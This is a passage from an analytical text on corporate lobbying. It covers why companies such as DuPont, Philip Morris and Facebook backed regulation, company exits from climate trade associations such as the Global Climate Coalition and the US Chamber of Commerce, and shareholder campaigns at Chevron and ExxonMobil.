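Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, gives a less flattering account of the same episode. He argues that the companies mainly preferred the status quo, and joined the coalition behind the bill so that they could shape a law that looked inevitable. The difference in motive matters to legislators who count on a company's support. A company that wants to burden competitors should keep pushing when a bill is in trouble, but one that was only hedging should lose interest once the threat has passed.

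### Chemicals, cigarettes and social media

The chemical company DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in refrigerators, foam and aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. According to the campaign paper *Du Pont*, the company's chairman dismissed the theory in a trade magazine as "a science fiction tale". DuPont promised to stop production if credible evidence appeared, and in 1980 it helped found an association that opposed further regulation.

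In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces the change to several causes. British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica the year before, and DuPont's own scientists had concluded that growing production would do serious damage. CFCs were also no longer very profitable, and the substitutes DuPont was developing would sell for five to ten times the price. Customers wouldn't pay that while they could still buy CFCs, so only governments could create a market for the substitutes.

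DuPont also wanted the limits to be international. American producers had already lost about 20% of the world market because of a US ban on most aerosol uses in the 1970s. *Clean Air Warrior*, from the environmental group NRDC, makes the same point about the Reagan administration, which knew that American companies would suffer if they alone had to stop using CFCs. The 1987 Montreal Protocol cut production by half, and in March 1988, within a week of a report that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the finances that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think nobody needed to, because the company had effectively made the decision in 1986.

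DuPont gained less than it expected from the regulation it had invited. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, and Congress taxed the extra profits on CFCs and limited some of the substitutes.

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, joined other tobacco companies in suing to stop the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes in the 1990s, but then became the main corporate supporter of a law giving the FDA that power. Versions of the law passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008 before Congress enacted it in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009). Philip Morris had more market share to protect than its competitors. By late 2008 it sold 50.4% of the cigarettes in the United States, according to a Washington Examiner column, *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco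 industry’*.

Smaller competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". An analyst quoted in Oneindia (2007) said that Reynolds American, which made Camel, feared being stuck with a 10% market share, presumably because advertising limits make it hard for any brand to catch the leader. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a Reynolds spokesman called it the "most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades". These critics also had commercial interests, so a legislator should discount their opposition for the same reason as Philip Morris's support.

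The company's internal documents, made public through litigation, suggest more motives. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) concludes that the company wanted to look responsible, and that regulation might protect it from lawsuits. UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) reports that in the company's market research, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe.

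Facebook's campaign was more general. In March 2019 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called in the *Washington Post* for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. The company later ran advertisements noting that Congress had last passed comprehensive internet rules in 1996. Zuckerberg recommended basing privacy rules on the European Union's data protection regulation, which Facebook already had to follow, so it had already paid much of the cost of complying. In March 2021 Zuckerberg, whose company already had thousands of content reviewers, proposed to Congress that platforms should lose some of their legal immunity for users' posts unless they could show they had adequate systems for removing unlawful content.

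Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the immunity law, argued that weakening it would entrench Facebook. Zuckerberg had partly addressed that objection by suggesting that the required systems could depend on a platform's size. Facebook was also funding American Edge, a group that campaigned against tougher antitrust law for technology companies. The company seems to have wanted some kinds of regulation but not others, which is ordinary lobbying, but its advertisements made this sound like a general change of heart.

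### Self-interest doesn't make a claim false

DuPont stood to profit from limits on CFCs, and CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Knowing an endorser's motive helps a listener decide how much weight to give the endorsement, but it doesn't show what the rule's effects would be. In the calculation at the start of this section, the endorsement still raised belief from 30% to 46% even though the endorser stood to profit. Such an endorsement is weak evidence for the rule, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence against the rule.

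Self-interest can be useful, because a company that will profit has a reason to keep its promises. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend that environmentalists look for industries where some companies would gain from a rule, and form coalitions of "the green and the greedy".

Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from tobacco, arguing that health advocates repeatedly made compromises with cigarette companies that brought short-term gains but hurt their cause later. A 1965 law put warnings on cigarette packets but stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising. A later deal took cigarette advertisements off television and radio, but it also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been obliged to carry, which were reducing sales more than the advertisements were raising them. The advocates won their one clear victory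 in Congress, smoke-free flights, despite the industry's strong opposition.

The disagreement comes partly from differences between the industries. DuPont could sell refrigerator makers a less harmful product, while Philip Morris wanted to keep selling cigarettes. A coalition with a company looks safer when the company can still make money after the harm has stopped.

### Testing a company's support

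The most useful question for deciding whether the 2% or the 10% applies is whether the rule would bind the company proposing it. DuPont's 1988 decision ended its own product. The 2009 tobacco law is a more mixed case. It required large graphic warnings and let the FDA reduce nicotine, though not to zero. It also exempted products already on the market in February 2007 from the approval that new products would need, which favours whoever sells the most existing products. Legislators can also ask the company whether it would support the rule if the cost rose in proportion to revenue.

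One test of sincerity is whether the company held the view before the view became profitable. Xcel plainly did not. DuPont changed its mind when the science and its profits were both changing, so the timing doesn't show which of them persuaded it. An early position that cost the company money is strong evidence of sincerity, but a late one is weak evidence either way, since an honest company also changes its mind when the facts change.

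**What has the company spent to support its view?** Lobbying records can show whether a company's lobbyists work for the rule its chief executive supports in essays, and whether the company funds a group fighting that rule. But spending doesn't prove sincerity if the rule is profitable for the company, because the spending is then an investment. In Kennard's model, companies that gain from regulation contribute money for that reason. Spending shows that a company wants a rule, and whether the rule binds the company helps show why.

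A company's support for a rule it would profit from is more convincing when disinterested experts agree. Suppose these experts endorse 80% of necessary rules and 20% of unnecessary ones. If they endorse the rule, the probability that it is necessary rises from 46%, based on the company's support alone, to about 77%. If they don't, it falls to about 18%. With only the experts' endorsement, the probability would be 63%, so the company's support still adds some evidence.

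The experts have to be independent. DuPont and other chemical companies spent an estimated $3–5 million on ozone research in the 1970s while asking Congress to wait for the results. The scientific panel whose findings preceded DuPont's 1988 decision had only one member from industry. Experts can also support a rule's aim but object to its terms. Glantz and colleagues wanted a strong tobacco law but opposed giving the industry non-voting seats on the committee that would advise the FDA.

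## Leaving the trade association: oil, power and technology companies on climate

A company can publicly call for regulation while paying an association to fight it privately. Facebook came close to doing this during its campaign for new internet rules. Leaving the association ends the contradiction, at least formally. Climate policy has an unusually long record of such exits, from the British oil company BP in 1996 to the French oil company Total in 2021.

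### How an exit could change a law

When a trade association tells Congress that an emissions limit is unworkable, it is making a claim about all its members. Few legislators can check the engineering, so they rely partly on nobody in the industry disagreeing. One oil company saying it can meet the limit is enough to disprove the claim that no oil company can, but it does much less to weaken the claim that the limit would be expensive for most of them. The effect also depends on which company leaves. If Apple quits a business association, a steelmaker's complaint about energy costs is as plausible as before, because Apple doesn't make steel.

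Members who leave also take their dues with them, so a threat to leave may be enough to change the association's position. Suppose, as an invented example, that an association collects $20 million a year in dues. Moderates, who pay $3 million of that, will leave unless it stops fighting a climate bill, and hardliners, who pay $5 million, will leave if it stops. The moderates' threat can fail because the association would lose less in dues by continuing to fight. If the moderates then leave, the hardliners' share of the dues rises from 25% to 29%, and fewer moderates remain to make the next threat, as in Hirschman's example of the Nigerian railway.

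American associations are especially vulnerable to threats from hardliners. Wilson (2001), a review of research on business and politics, describes the political scientist Cathie Jo Martin's explanation of why many executives supported national health insurance in the 1990s but their associations didn't. If an umbrella body such as the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, compromises, it risks losing members to a rival that calls the compromise a betrayal. Small companies also tend to have more influence in such bodies than large ones. Bargains are easier to strike in Denmark and other countries where one association speaks for most employers, because disappointed members have nowhere else to go.

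A moderate member can usually hope, at most, that the association will drop the subject. Even that would help, since a legislator who hears nothing from the association has one fewer reason to vote no.

Companies also give up less by leaving than it seems. If the Chamber wins a corporate tax cut, companies that have quit get it too. Leaving is therefore a weaker sign of commitment than the headlines suggest, unless the company loses allies or services it needs.

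### Does business have to be united to win?

All this assumes that unity helps an industry. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1958 that a group needs both resources and unity to be powerful. In *Power without Efficacy* (2007), the sociologist Mark Mizruchi calls the idea a staple of political thought, but he notes evidence that complicates it, including mixed results on whether close-knit military units perform better.

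Mark Smith, in *American Business and Political Power* (2000), found that American business was more likely to lose when it united. He studied lawmaking since the Second World War and used the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to identify the issues on which business agreed. Those issues, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also attract the most media attention and bring out labor unions and public interest groups. Business won these fights when the public was on its side. It did better on technical questions that divided companies or drew little outside attention.

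Smith's research doesn't show that a company helps its industry by leaving, because it compared different issues, while an exit changes which companies are on each side of a single issue. Air pollution would still get on the evening news if three utilities left the Chamber. Wilson admired the research but thought the argument relied too heavily on some of the statistics, because public opinion and "pro-business" policy are both hard to measure.

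The broadest evidence comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008). The researchers asked a sample of Washington lobbyists, weighted toward the most active organizations, to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. They grouped participants who wanted the same outcome into 214 "sides", whether or not those participants worked together.

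The side with more resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on how resources were measured, which is about what chance would produce. One reason is that rich and poor groups were often on the same side, so they won or lost together. A group's wealth was only weakly correlated with its allies' wealth, at 0.05 to 0.31. Money on one side also attracted money on the other. Having allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee chairs and senior agency officials, did help. So did defending existing policy, since only 41% of the issues saw any policy change in four years.

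The campaign against the telephone tax shows that a united lobby can still fail. In 1999 nearly 100 phone companies, trade associations and consumer groups set out to abolish the 3% tax, which dated from the Spanish-American War. They had no organized opponent, and only two members of the House voted against repeal in 2000. But the Senate had other priorities, the budget surplus disappeared, and the proposal died.

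Baumgartner and colleagues didn't measure whether industries had split, so their study bears on exits only indirectly. But it suggests that when a company changes sides, the money it takes with it is unlikely to make much difference. The company might accomplish more if its switch gives a committee chair a reason to act. The study also implies that an exit matters more when the association wants to pass a new law than when it wants to stop one, because an association that only has to block a bill can lose several members and still win.

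Mizruchi argues that the leaders of large American companies could act together as a group in the three decades after the Second World War. Through bodies such as the Committee for Economic Development, they accepted some regulation, dealt with unions and proposed national policies, because a fairly active state, strong unions and the big banks constrained them. In the 1970s and 1980s, business helped to weaken the state and the unions, the banks lost influence, and executives turned to their own companies' short-term results. Overlapping board memberships, which had helped to hold the group together, also became less common. More than 90 people sat on five or more major American boards in 1974, but only one did by 2012.

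Mizruchi and Chu (2025), in *The power of fragmented elites*, point out that the corporate elite's economic gains, relative to everyone else's, were at a historic low when it was united and reached historic highs after it fragmented. Much else changed between the two periods, so the comparison can't show that division made executives richer, but it does make it hard to believe that they needed unity to prosper. Scholars also dispute whether the elite fragmented. Domhoff (2015), in *Is the Corporate Elite Fractured, or Is There Continuing Corporate Dominance?*, sets Mizruchi's view that it did against the claim that corporate leaders remain united. Mizruchi has since defended his view, in *Fractured?*, against another critic, Andrew Collins.

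If Mizruchi is right, exits from trade associations should matter less than they once did, because legislators already expect companies to disagree with one another. None of these studies compared one industry before and after a split. The climate cases allow such a comparison, but there are only a few.

### The Global Climate Coalition

The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade association for American industry, formed the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, a year after the climate scientist James Hansen's testimony on global warming alarmed Congress. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from tax filings, archives, interviews and 842 press reports. The coalition began with 16 organizations and peaked at 79 in 1991. On average, electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries supplied about 45% of the members, and oil and gas only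 15%. But the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main association, belonged from the start, so all the big oil companies were represented through it.

The coalition told Congress and treaty negotiators that the science was uncertain, that limits would cost too much, and that the United States shouldn't act unless developing countries did. The first argument became difficult to sustain in December 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses the research, reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate. That month the coalition's own scientists told it in a memorandum that the contrarians' arguments were almost all wrong. The coalition carried on anyway and joined a public attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the IPCC chapter on human influence, but the attack backfired.

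BP left the coalition in October 1996, according to Brulle, although many accounts date its exit to 1997. Companies each paid between $2,500 and $10,000 in 1994, when the coalition's income was just over $400,000, so BP can't have supplied more than about 2.5% of it. In 1997, after BP had left, income reached its highest recorded level of $1.7 million. The approaching climate treaty evidently attracted more money than BP's departure drove away.

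### Browne at Stanford

In a speech at Stanford University on May 19, 1997, BP's chief executive, John Browne, accepted that there was an effective consensus among leading scientists about human influence on the climate, but stressed that much remained uncertain (Browne 1997, *Climate Change Speech*). He argued that the time to consider policy was when "the possibility cannot be discounted", without waiting for proof. He promised that BP would control its own emissions, pay for research, join forest conservation projects and build its solar business to $1 billion in annual sales within about a decade.

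Browne's speech was less radical than its reputation suggests. He called sudden, drastic restrictions on carbon "surely wrong". He said solar power would supplement oil and gas, and that growing demand for oil would be very profitable for efficient companies. He estimated that BP's operations emitted about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, and that the total was about 95 million including the fuel its customers burned. The promise to control emissions covered the 9 million. He preferred market-based systems, such as trading in emission permits, to "regulation alone", but he didn't ask for a particular law.

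The break still shocked the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*, one industry figure said "He's out of the church", and a Sierra Club campaigner said the oil industry was split. William O'Keefe, the API's executive vice president, portrayed the speech as nothing unusual. He also headed the Global Climate Coalition, which BP had left while remaining in the API.

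In an interview with Murray (2022), *Former BP Head Reflects on His Call for Climate Action*, Browne said that most of his peers had thought the speech "eminently ignorable". He also said that he would probably have welcomed more regulation, because directors who cut emissions voluntarily can be accused of neglecting their shareholders, and a legal requirement protects them from that accusation. This reason has little to do with burdening competitors. But he added that BP had wanted to take part when others discussed its future, which sounds more like the hedging that Grumbach saw in companies that joined the 2009 climate coalition.

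In July 1997, two months after Browne's speech, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The Global Climate Coalition had lobbied for it and was meeting members of Congress every week. BP's dissent didn't lead any senator to vote no, perhaps because Browne hadn't disagreed with the resolution's terms. A dissenter who accepts the science but takes no position on a bill doesn't challenge the association's arguments about the bill.

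### The coalition empties

Other large companies followed BP, but most left when the Kyoto Protocol, agreed in December 1997, was already in trouble in Washington.

| Company | Left the coalition | Prospects of the Kyoto treaty in the US |
|---|---|---|
| BP | October 1996 | Talks under way, and the Clinton administration now favored binding limits |
| Shell | 1998 | Governments had agreed the text, but it broke the Senate's conditions |
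| Ford | December 1999 | President Clinton had not sent it to the Senate |
| DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors | January to March 2000 | Still no vote in sight |

Brulle gives two explanations for the exits. One is that shareholder resolutions and a campaign by the environmental group Ozone Action made membership embarrassing. The other, from a coalition official, is that many companies thought the Senate would never ratify the treaty and "turned their attention elsewhere". The official's explanation fits the timing better. When the coalition tried to raise money for a new campaign in 1998, members weren't interested because they thought they had already won. The two explanations are compatible, though, since it is easier to give in to campaigners over a membership that no longer seems useful.

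In March 2000 the Global Climate Coalition limited its membership to trade associations, so companies could support it through their own associations without being members. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Kyoto treaty in March 2001, and talking points for a White House meeting with the coalition that June listed its input as part of the reason. The coalition announced in January 2002 that it was disbanding, with its "mission accomplished", in Grist's words.

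The exits therefore improved some companies' reputations and eventually embarrassed the coalition, but they didn't save the treaty. BP gained the most. The Environmental Defense Fund, a large American environmental group, worked with it on emissions trading, and by the end of 2001 BP had cut emissions from its operations to 10% below their 1990 level, years ahead of its target. BP's commitment didn't last as long as its reputation. Browne recalled in a later lecture, CCCEP's *A fractured future*, that he had reaffirmed BP's climate policy at Stanford in 2007 and resigned four days later. He left over an unrelated legal matter. BP closed its solar business in 2011.

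### An alternative to the associations

In January 2007 ten companies and four environmental groups launched the US Climate Action Partnership and asked Congress for a mandatory limit on emissions with tradable permits. The companies included BP, DuPont, General Electric, Alcoa and utilities such as Duke Energy, PG&E and PNM Resources, and more joined later. The partnership resembled the postwar bodies whose disappearance Mizruchi regrets, because executives negotiated with their usual opponents and published a detailed national policy. It also let dissenting companies speak through a second organization without leaving their trade associations, as BP did while remaining in the API.

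The partnership published a blueprint in January 2009, and Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey borrowed heavily from it. Their bill, which Alcoa and Noranda disagreed over, aimed to cut emissions to 17% below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. To win over companies and coal-state Democrats, it initially offered about 85% of the permits for free. The House passed it on June 26, 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against.

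If four supporters had changed their minds, the bill would have failed. The companies' support may well have been decisive, but so might any of the concessions or the lobbying by party leaders. Kennard's evidence covers which companies lobbied for the bill, but not how many votes they changed. The companies' clearest influence was on the text, where they helped decide who would get the free permits.

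The utilities' association, the Edison Electric Institute, changed its position without a walkout. Early in 2009 its members agreed to accept an 80% cut in emissions by 2050 if the law protected their customers from sudden price rises. Coal-burning and nuclear utilities then compromised on dividing the free permits half by emissions and half by sales, and the House bill used that formula. The members all expected some kind of law, and each needed the others' agreement to get its share of the permits. When members have something to bargain over, they can achieve more by arguing within an association than by leaving it.

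### The Chamber loses members

The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. In August 2009 it also demanded a public hearing on the science behind a separate plan by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to declare greenhouse gases a danger to public health. That declaration, the "endangerment finding", would let the agency regulate emissions under existing law. A Chamber official compared the proposed hearing to the Scopes trial of 1925, in which Tennessee prosecuted a teacher for teaching evolution.

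The Californian utility PG&E announced in September that it would leave the Chamber, accusing it of distorting climate science. PNM, a utility in New Mexico, and Exelon, which ran the country's largest group of nuclear power plants, followed within days. Apple resigned in early October. Nike gave up its board seat but remained a member, combining a partial exit with voice.

Self-interest explains some of these decisions. A price on carbon would have raised costs for Exelon's coal-burning competitors and barely affected its own reactors, and PG&E burned very little coal. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for PNM, which relied heavily on coal. PNM's support for a limit was the most convincing evidence that a coal-burning utility could cope with one. Apple's exit got more attention, though it provided almost no evidence about power stations.

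The Chamber softened its tone. Its president, Thomas Donohue, said that it supported federal climate legislation and a binding international agreement, but not this bill, and in November it welcomed the outline of a Senate compromise. But early in 2010 it challenged the endangerment finding in court. It had probably weighed the departing members against those who wanted it to fight. It could also afford the loss. Baumgartner and colleagues put its 2006 lobbying spending at $31 million, and it spent a similar sum on the 2010 congressional elections.

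The departures damaged the Chamber's claim to speak for all businesses. They also gave journalists a reason to check its membership figures. The Chamber had usually said that it represented three million businesses. When reporters questioned it that October, it acknowledged that it had about 300,000 members of its own and that the larger number counted the members of local chambers across the country.

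### Why the bill died

The Senate never voted on the Waxman-Markey bill or on a version of its own. In February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and the machinery maker Caterpillar left the Climate Action Partnership, and ConocoPhillips complained that the legislation treated oil refiners and natural gas unfairly. Companies can leave a coalition for regulation as easily as one against it, and these three left once the bill looked less likely to pass, as Grumbach's hedgers would have done. In April the Republican senator Lindsey Graham withdrew from the compromise he had been negotiating, and in July Democratic leaders gave up on the legislation.

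Economic interests explain much of this. Most bills needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and senators from states that mined coal, burned it or made steel with it had constituents who would pay more, and the exits did nothing to help them. Unemployment was close to 10%, which made the Chamber's warnings about jobs more persuasive than usual.

Elections contributed at least as much to the climate bill's failure. The Democrats had 60 senators for only a few months, until a Republican won a special election in Massachusetts in January 2010, and President Obama had put health reform first. That November the Republicans gained 63 seats and control of the House, ending any chance of a similar bill for years.

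The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in 2013 that the partnership's members had believed in an inside bargain, in which executives and environmentalists would agree on a plan and moderate Republicans would follow. But conservative groups and media had already turned Republican voters against climate policy, and Republican politicians feared a primary challenge more than they valued a utility executive's approval. Supporters of the climate bill also had nothing comparable to the network of activists that supporters of health reform had built in many states.

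Skocpol's critics answered that she let Obama off too lightly, since he had done far less for the climate bill than for health reform. The comparison is also a little unfair, because health reform offered people insurance while the climate bill offered them higher energy prices and a benefit decades away. Still, her argument explains, as the others don't, why so much business support won over so few Republicans. It also fits Smith's finding that public backing matters more than business unity. A company's exit gives politicians political cover to support a rule, but that helps them little when the threat comes from their own voters.

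### Shell, Total and the oil associations

Companies began leaving again ten years later. In April 2019 Shell, under pressure from investors, published a comparison of its own climate policy with those of 19 associations it belonged to. Shell found some differences with nine of them, including the API and the Chamber, and decided to leave one, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, which represents refiners. Shell objected that the association hadn't endorsed the goal of the 2015 Paris climate agreement and disagreed with the company about carbon pricing. In February 2020 BP left the same association and two regional ones.

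Publishing the comparison may have been more useful than leaving. A legislator who heard from the API in 2019 could look up where one of its largest members disagreed with it, which nobody could have done when BP left the Global Climate Coalition. Publishing it also allowed Shell to stay in the API on the grounds that it could change the association from within.

Total went further and left the API in January 2021. It objected that the API supported weakening rules on methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from gas wells, and opposed subsidies for electric cars. It also complained that the API had backed political candidates who opposed American membership of the Paris agreement. No other large oil company followed it.

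Ten weeks after Total announced its exit, the API endorsed a price on carbon. This is the best evidence that an exit changed an association's position, but Joe Biden had become president five days after the announcement, and his party had just won the Senate. The API had strong reasons to move even if Total had stayed. It also didn't put much effort into getting a carbon price. In June 2021 the environmental group Greenpeace released a secretly filmed interview in which an ExxonMobil lobbyist said that a carbon tax would never happen and that supporting one gave the company a talking point.

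In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law so far, which relied mostly on subsidies and included a fee on methane leaks. The API and the Chamber opposed it, and it passed the Senate 51 to 50 with no Republican votes. In the summer of 2025 a Republican Congress phased out many of the subsidies and postponed the methane fee for a decade. The associations lost the first vote and largely won the second, and control of Congress explains both results better than any company's exit does.

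### Where the companies and associations stand now

BP announced a "reset" in February 2025. It cut planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year, raised spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year, and dropped its goal of producing less oil and gas by 2030. Some investors, including the activist fund Elliott, had pushed for change because BP's shares had lagged its competitors'. The board then chose Meg O'Neill, the head of the Australian gas producer Woodside, as chief executive from April 2026.

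Shell loosened one of its climate targets in 2024, and in March 2025 it said it would hold oil output steady to 2030 and sell more liquefied natural gas every year. These retreats are a reason to doubt that leaving a trade association commits a company to much, because a later chief executive can reverse the policy behind the exit without rejoining the association.

The associations have changed their language more than their lobbying. The Chamber has said since 2021 that it supports market-based climate policy, but in December 2024 it joined the API in suing Vermont over a state law that would charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage. The API also supported Congress's repeal in early 2025 of the EPA's rule for collecting the methane fee.

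Yet the API hasn't fully returned to its 1990s position. In July 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw the endangerment finding that the Chamber had fought in 2010. The API's president, Mike Sommers, said in January 2026 that the API supported withdrawing the finding for vehicles but not for stationary sources such as oil and gas facilities.

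## Investors who use their votes to change a company's politics

Investors pressed Shell to review its memberships in trade associations. In the United States, investors mostly apply this kind of pressure through shareholder proposals, which are resolutions they put to a vote at a listed company's annual meeting. A proposal lets investors who can't run a company, and may not want to sell its shares, argue publicly about its politics.

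### How a proposal gets to a vote

Few shareholders attend annual meetings. Most read a proxy statement that the company sends beforehand, then authorize someone else, usually the company's managers, to vote their shares as instructed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, introduced its shareholder proposal rule in 1942, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Shareholder Engagement in Flux* (2026). The current version, Rule 14a-8, requires companies to include shareholders' proposals in the proxy statement. Without it, investors who wanted a vote on a proposal would generally have to pay to send their own documents to the other shareholders.

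An investor can file a proposal after holding $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Each investor can file only one proposal per meeting, and it cannot exceed 500 words.

The company can exclude a proposal for procedural mistakes or on any of 13 other grounds. Companies and investors fight most often over "ordinary business", which covers matters that managers should decide, such as which suppliers to use. A proposal about ordinary business can still go to a vote if it raises a significant policy issue, and the SEC has changed its position several times on what counts. Companies can also exclude a proposal that recently won too little support. The minimum is 5% if it has been voted on once in the past five years, 15% if twice and 25% if three times. An investor who expects to lose may therefore count 15% as a success.

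Even a majority vote doesn't usually oblige the board to act. State law gives the board the power to run the company, so investors generally word their proposals as requests. But if directors ignore a majority, large investors may vote against them the next year, often on the advice of firms such as ISS and Glass Lewis.

In a contest for board seats, an investor nominates candidates against the company's own, and those with the most votes become directors even if the existing board objects. The investor has to pay for the campaign, which can cost millions of dollars. The new directors owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, so the investor who nominated them can't give them orders.

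### Chevron and ExxonMobil

In May 2020 BNP Paribas Asset Management, the fund business of a French bank, asked Chevron to report on whether its climate lobbying, including lobbying by its trade associations, was consistent with the Paris agreement. Shareholders approved the proposal with about 53% of the vote, against the board's advice. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, voted for it. Chevron published a report that December and remained a member of the American Petroleum Institute and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

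The contest at ExxonMobil a year later went further. Engine No. 1, a new investment fund, owned about 0.02% of the company, worth around $40 million when the campaign began in December 2020. It nominated four directors with energy industry experience, which it said Exxon's outside directors lacked. It argued that Exxon had wasted money on unprofitable projects and had no convincing plan for falling oil demand. Exxon lost $22 billion in 2020, which made the first argument easy to believe.

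The fund needed other shareholders to vote for its candidates for Exxon's board. CalSTRS, which pays the pensions of California's teachers, backed it early. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, whose funds together held about a fifth of Exxon's shares, each voted for at least two of the candidates. In May 2021 three of the four won seats on the twelve-member board. At the same meeting, shareholders called for a report on Exxon's lobbying and payments to trade associations, with about 56% of votes in favor, and another on whether its climate lobbying fit the Paris agreement, with about 64% in favor.

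None of these votes was clearly against the voters' own interests, because the big funds also own shares in most other industries. But the votes showed legislators that Exxon's managers couldn't claim to speak for its owners on climate lobbying.

Before the contest, Exxon had cut its spending plans and promised $3 billion for low-emission projects by 2025. In December 2021 it raised the pledge to $15 billion by 2027, and the next month it set a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The goal doesn't cover emissions from the fuel its customers burn, a distinction Browne also drew for BP in 1997. In 2023 Exxon agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. In December 2025 it cut its planned low-carbon spending through 2030 from $30 billion to $20 billion.

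There is even less sign that the vote changed Exxon's lobbying. Exxon disclosed more about its lobbying and trade associations but stayed in the API. Greenpeace released its secretly filmed interview with the Exxon lobbyist about a month after the meeting, too soon for the new directors to have changed much. But Engine No. 1 had won largely by arguing that Exxon's returns were poor, so the new directors didn't have a clear mandate to change the company's politics.

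### How companies and regulators pushed back

In January 2024 Exxon sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and the Dutch group Follow This, in a federal court in Texas. They had proposed that the company cut emissions faster, including emissions from customers' use of its products. Exxon argued that the proposal concerned ordinary business and that similar ones had won little support in earlier votes. The investors withdrew it within weeks, but Exxon kept suing. The judge dropped Follow This from the case because a Texas court had no authority over it, then dismissed the rest in June after Arjuna promised not to file similar proposals. CalPERS, California's main public pension fund, voted against all of Exxon's directors in protest, but all of them won easily. Exxon's 2025 proxy statement contained no shareholder proposals.

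Some of the asset managers that had supported climate votes were also retreating. Investors had formed Climate Action 100+ in 2017 to press the companies with the largest emissions. In February 2024 the asset management arms of JPMorgan and State Street left the alliance, and BlackRock moved its membership to its smaller international business. State Street and BlackRock objected to a new phase in which members would press companies to cut emissions as well as disclose them. Republicans in Congress were investigating the alliance for possible antitrust violations, and several Republican-led states had withdrawn public money from BlackRock.

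BlackRock supported 47% of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2021 and about 4% in the year to June 2024. It said the newer proposals were too prescriptive or covered things companies already did. That probably explains part of the drop, because SEC guidance from 2021 had allowed more such proposals to reach a vote. It is not known how much political pressure also contributed.

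The SEC staff withdrew the 2021 guidance in February 2025, so a policy issue now had to be significant for the particular company, not just for society. The staff also warned investors with more than 5% of a company that pressuring its managers, for instance by making votes for directors depend on a policy change, could subject them to heavier reporting duties. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies.

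Companies that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal normally asked the SEC staff to confirm that they wouldn't object. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and all of them in August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). Companies must still give the SEC and the investor 80 days' notice (Debevoise, *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process*, 2026), and an investor who disagrees can sue. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted five such lawsuits in a month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. New York City's pension funds sued AT&T, but an investor with $2,000 of shares probably can't afford to sue.

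The number of shareholder proposals fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), and no environmental proposal won a majority in either year. Environmental and social proposals fell much faster, from 482 to 275, and the number that reached a vote fell from 239 to 162, according to the forum's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (2026). The share that reached a vote therefore rose from about 50% to 59%. This gives some support to SEC chairman Paul Atkins, who called the season a "proof of concept" for settling disputes without his staff. But investors may not have filed the proposals that companies were most likely to exclude.

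In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. The SEC argues in its fact sheet that the rule exceeds the commission's legal authority, forces it to interpret state law, and has stopped states from developing their own rules. Under a second change, managers could more often choose how to vote other shareholders' proxies on proposals that an investor raises at a meeting but that aren't in the proxy statement, unless those shareholders had opted out.

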